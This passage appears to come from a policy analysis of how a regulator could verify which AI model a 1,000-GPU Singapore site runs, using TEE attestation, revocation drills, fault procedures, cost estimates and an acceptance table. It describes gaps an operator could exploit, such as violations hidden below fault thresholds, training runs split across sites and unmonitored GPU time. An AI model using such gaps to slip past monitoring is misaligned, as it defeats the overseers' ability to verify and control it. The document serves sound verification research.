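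University researchers have done much of the public testing of TEEs, and attacks such as DDRop show how valuable that testing is. Testing a whole monitored site is a bigger job. Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception, and they considered it not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Cankaya points to relevant security research by the security company Tampersec and the SL5 task force, which is named after the highest level in a RAND scheme for protecting AI models.

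When someone finds a flaw in a firmware version, the regulator has to stop accepting that version quickly. A drill could test this. Without warning, the regulator would declare a version unsafe, and every server would have seven days to install a replacement or be dropped from the approved list. If an update took half an hour and the operator updated 12 servers at a time, the whole site would need five and a half hours and never lose more than a tenth of its capacity. Reviewing the replacement and approving its new R would probably take most of the seven days.

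Some flaws have no software fix. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that TEEs build particular cryptographic methods into the hardware. If one became unsafe, the operator would have to replace the chip. The regulator and the operator should agree beforehand on a fallback, such as guards at the site or a larger sample of reruns. Otherwise, the regulator will have to choose between shutting the site and accepting reports it knows someone could forge.

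They also have to decide what to do with old reports. If an attacker could have used the flaw since January, every report since January is weaker evidence. Commitments to the logs help because they let the regulator rerun extra samples from those months.

### Separating faults from cheating

A verifier can't tell from a failed check alone whether the operator cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya points out that an operator who can plausibly blame every failure on a malfunction has less to fear from cheating, while a verifier who treats every bug as a violation will soon destroy the agreement. As an example of the second danger, Cankaya mentions the overconfident intelligence assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

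Cankaya proposes a trial period to learn which faults are normal and what causes them, followed by an agreed procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage. The procedure must end with a finding of either technical error or malice. The steps investigators would take are still undecided.

For the site in Singapore, the regulator could start by repeating the check. If it failed again, the operator would run the same request on another server, and then the original records would be examined in the sealed room. As a last resort, investigators would open the server. Ansari draws a useful lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations, and reporting a fault is separate from deciding who is liable. Operators that expect a fine for every fault they report have a reason to hide faults.

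The trial would also show how many faults to tolerate. Suppose an honest site averages two unexplained faults a month, and that they occur independently. The chance of seven or more in one month is about 0.45 per cent, or roughly once in 18 years. Seven faults would therefore be a reasonable trigger for a full investigation. A cheat could still hide a few violations below that limit each month, so the regulator should also look for patterns, such as faults that always affect the same servers.

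### Who would set the pass marks

The certificates AI companies already hold don't establish which model a particular server ran at a given time. Ansari lists Anthropic's, which include SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. Auditors award these after examining how a company manages its security or its AI systems. The Confidential Computing Consortium has a taxonomy of TEEs and related technologies, which gives engineers a common vocabulary but doesn't specify how many false failures a regulator should accept.

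Standards for network taps are further along in telecommunications. Cankaya notes that some European operators use taps that meet the lawful-interception standards of ETSI, a European standards body, and that about 100 service providers use one American supplier's probe. These taps show that private companies can run monitoring equipment to an official specification, but they also give the authorities access to communications, which an AI company would want to avoid.

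Ansari doubts that AI companies could supply the whole system through self-regulation, because an attestation needs an independent party to verify it. An accredited laboratory could fill that role and run the tests described above, but it would need money and staff. The United States also has no accreditation system yet for auditors in the related field of chip exports. Commercial demand for private AI funds much of the work on attestation. It is less likely to fund a fault procedure or an active warden, so those will probably depend on governments and charitable funders.

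### Cost and time

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 each, the 1,000 GPUs cost $30 million, so the limits are $3 million and $300,000.

The larger target looks achievable. Confidential mode would take about 4 per cent of the site's capacity, equivalent to GPUs worth $1.2 million. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time jobs. At an assumed $60,000 per job, that costs about $250,000 a year, or $1.26 million over five years. Together these come to about 8 per cent, which leaves some money for inspections and reruns. This site can't meet the 1 per cent target, because either item alone would exceed it.

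Larger sites have an advantage because many costs are fixed. The number of records to recheck doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so an evaluation room for 10,000 GPUs would cost little more than one for 1,000. Running the same guard post for five years would cost only 0.4 per cent as much as 10,000 GPUs. Confidential mode would still slow the work by about 4 per cent, so an operator would need either faster confidential computing or customers who already pay for it to reach 1 per cent.

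The time needed depends mainly on whether the scheme needs new chips. IAPS thinks the authorities could implement some methods, including delay-based location checks, in about a year. Ansari estimates two to three years for attested inference, which would mean late 2028 or 2029 at the large providers, and thinks the cheapest single improvement would be to make existing attestation available to those providers' customers. Harack and colleagues at Oxford estimate a few years for verifying international agreements.

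Redesigning chips takes longer. An older estimate by Aarne and colleagues, which Ansari cites, is five and a half to eight years, including the time for the new chips to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the process would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that by then a few companies may no longer dominate advanced chip production, which would make it harder for governments to require the mechanisms. This risk is a good reason to start the research now, but not to delay schemes that use existing chips.

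### An acceptance sheet for 1,000 GPUs

The sheet below applies these tests to the new Singapore site, for a domestic regulator checking a commercial company. The pass marks are examples, and a real regulator would set its own.

| Test | Pass mark | Could the site pass in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | An inspector finds all 1,000 GPUs at the declared address | Yes, by inspection. Nvidia's location service can't attest GPUs in confidential mode |
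| Full-size operation | All 125 servers send valid reports for a month under normal load | Probably |
| Complete measurement | Every staged change alters R or stops the program | Partly. Testers can cover the settings they know about |
| Reproducible build | Two teams get the same R | Possibly, with open-source software prepared for it |
| Error rates | No false failures in three weeks, and 59 of 59 staged violations caught | Unknown until someone runs the trial |
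| Adversarial testing | Attackers with spare servers and three months can't forge a report | No, unless independent guards control access to the servers |
| Revocation | Every server updated or rejected within seven days | Probably for flaws with a software fix, but not for DDRop |
| Faults and cheating | Both sides have signed a procedure that ends in a finding | No, though they could write one without new technology |
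| Hidden training | Less than 10<sup>24</sup> unexplained operations in a year | Possibly, if power meters and sample reruns keep the error below about 3.5 per cent |
| Hidden use of another model | No GPU time unaccounted for | No |
| Cost | Below 10 per cent of the hardware's price | Probably, but not below 1 per cent |

Hidden training is easier to rule out here than at the 10,000-GPU site. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 of them perform about 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year, and a forbidden run would take up about 3.5 per cent of that. With an error of 3 per cent, it would take about 14 months for the unexplained work to be enough for such a run. The regulator would still have to add up the unexplained work across all the company's sites, because a run could be split between them.

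The same 3 per cent is too large to support the claim that the site serves only M. It equals 30 GPUs, and eight GPUs are enough to serve some very large models. The company could run a forbidden model for its own staff all year, and the site could still pass the hidden-training test. Once the site had passed the tests of its measurements and error rates and had guards in place, the regulator could accept the narrower claim that the attested servers gave customers answers from M.

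A rival state would have to judge the evidence more strictly. A Chinese inspector could still count the GPUs in person, but valid reports from all 125 servers would be much weaker evidence, because American companies certify the keys that sign the reports.
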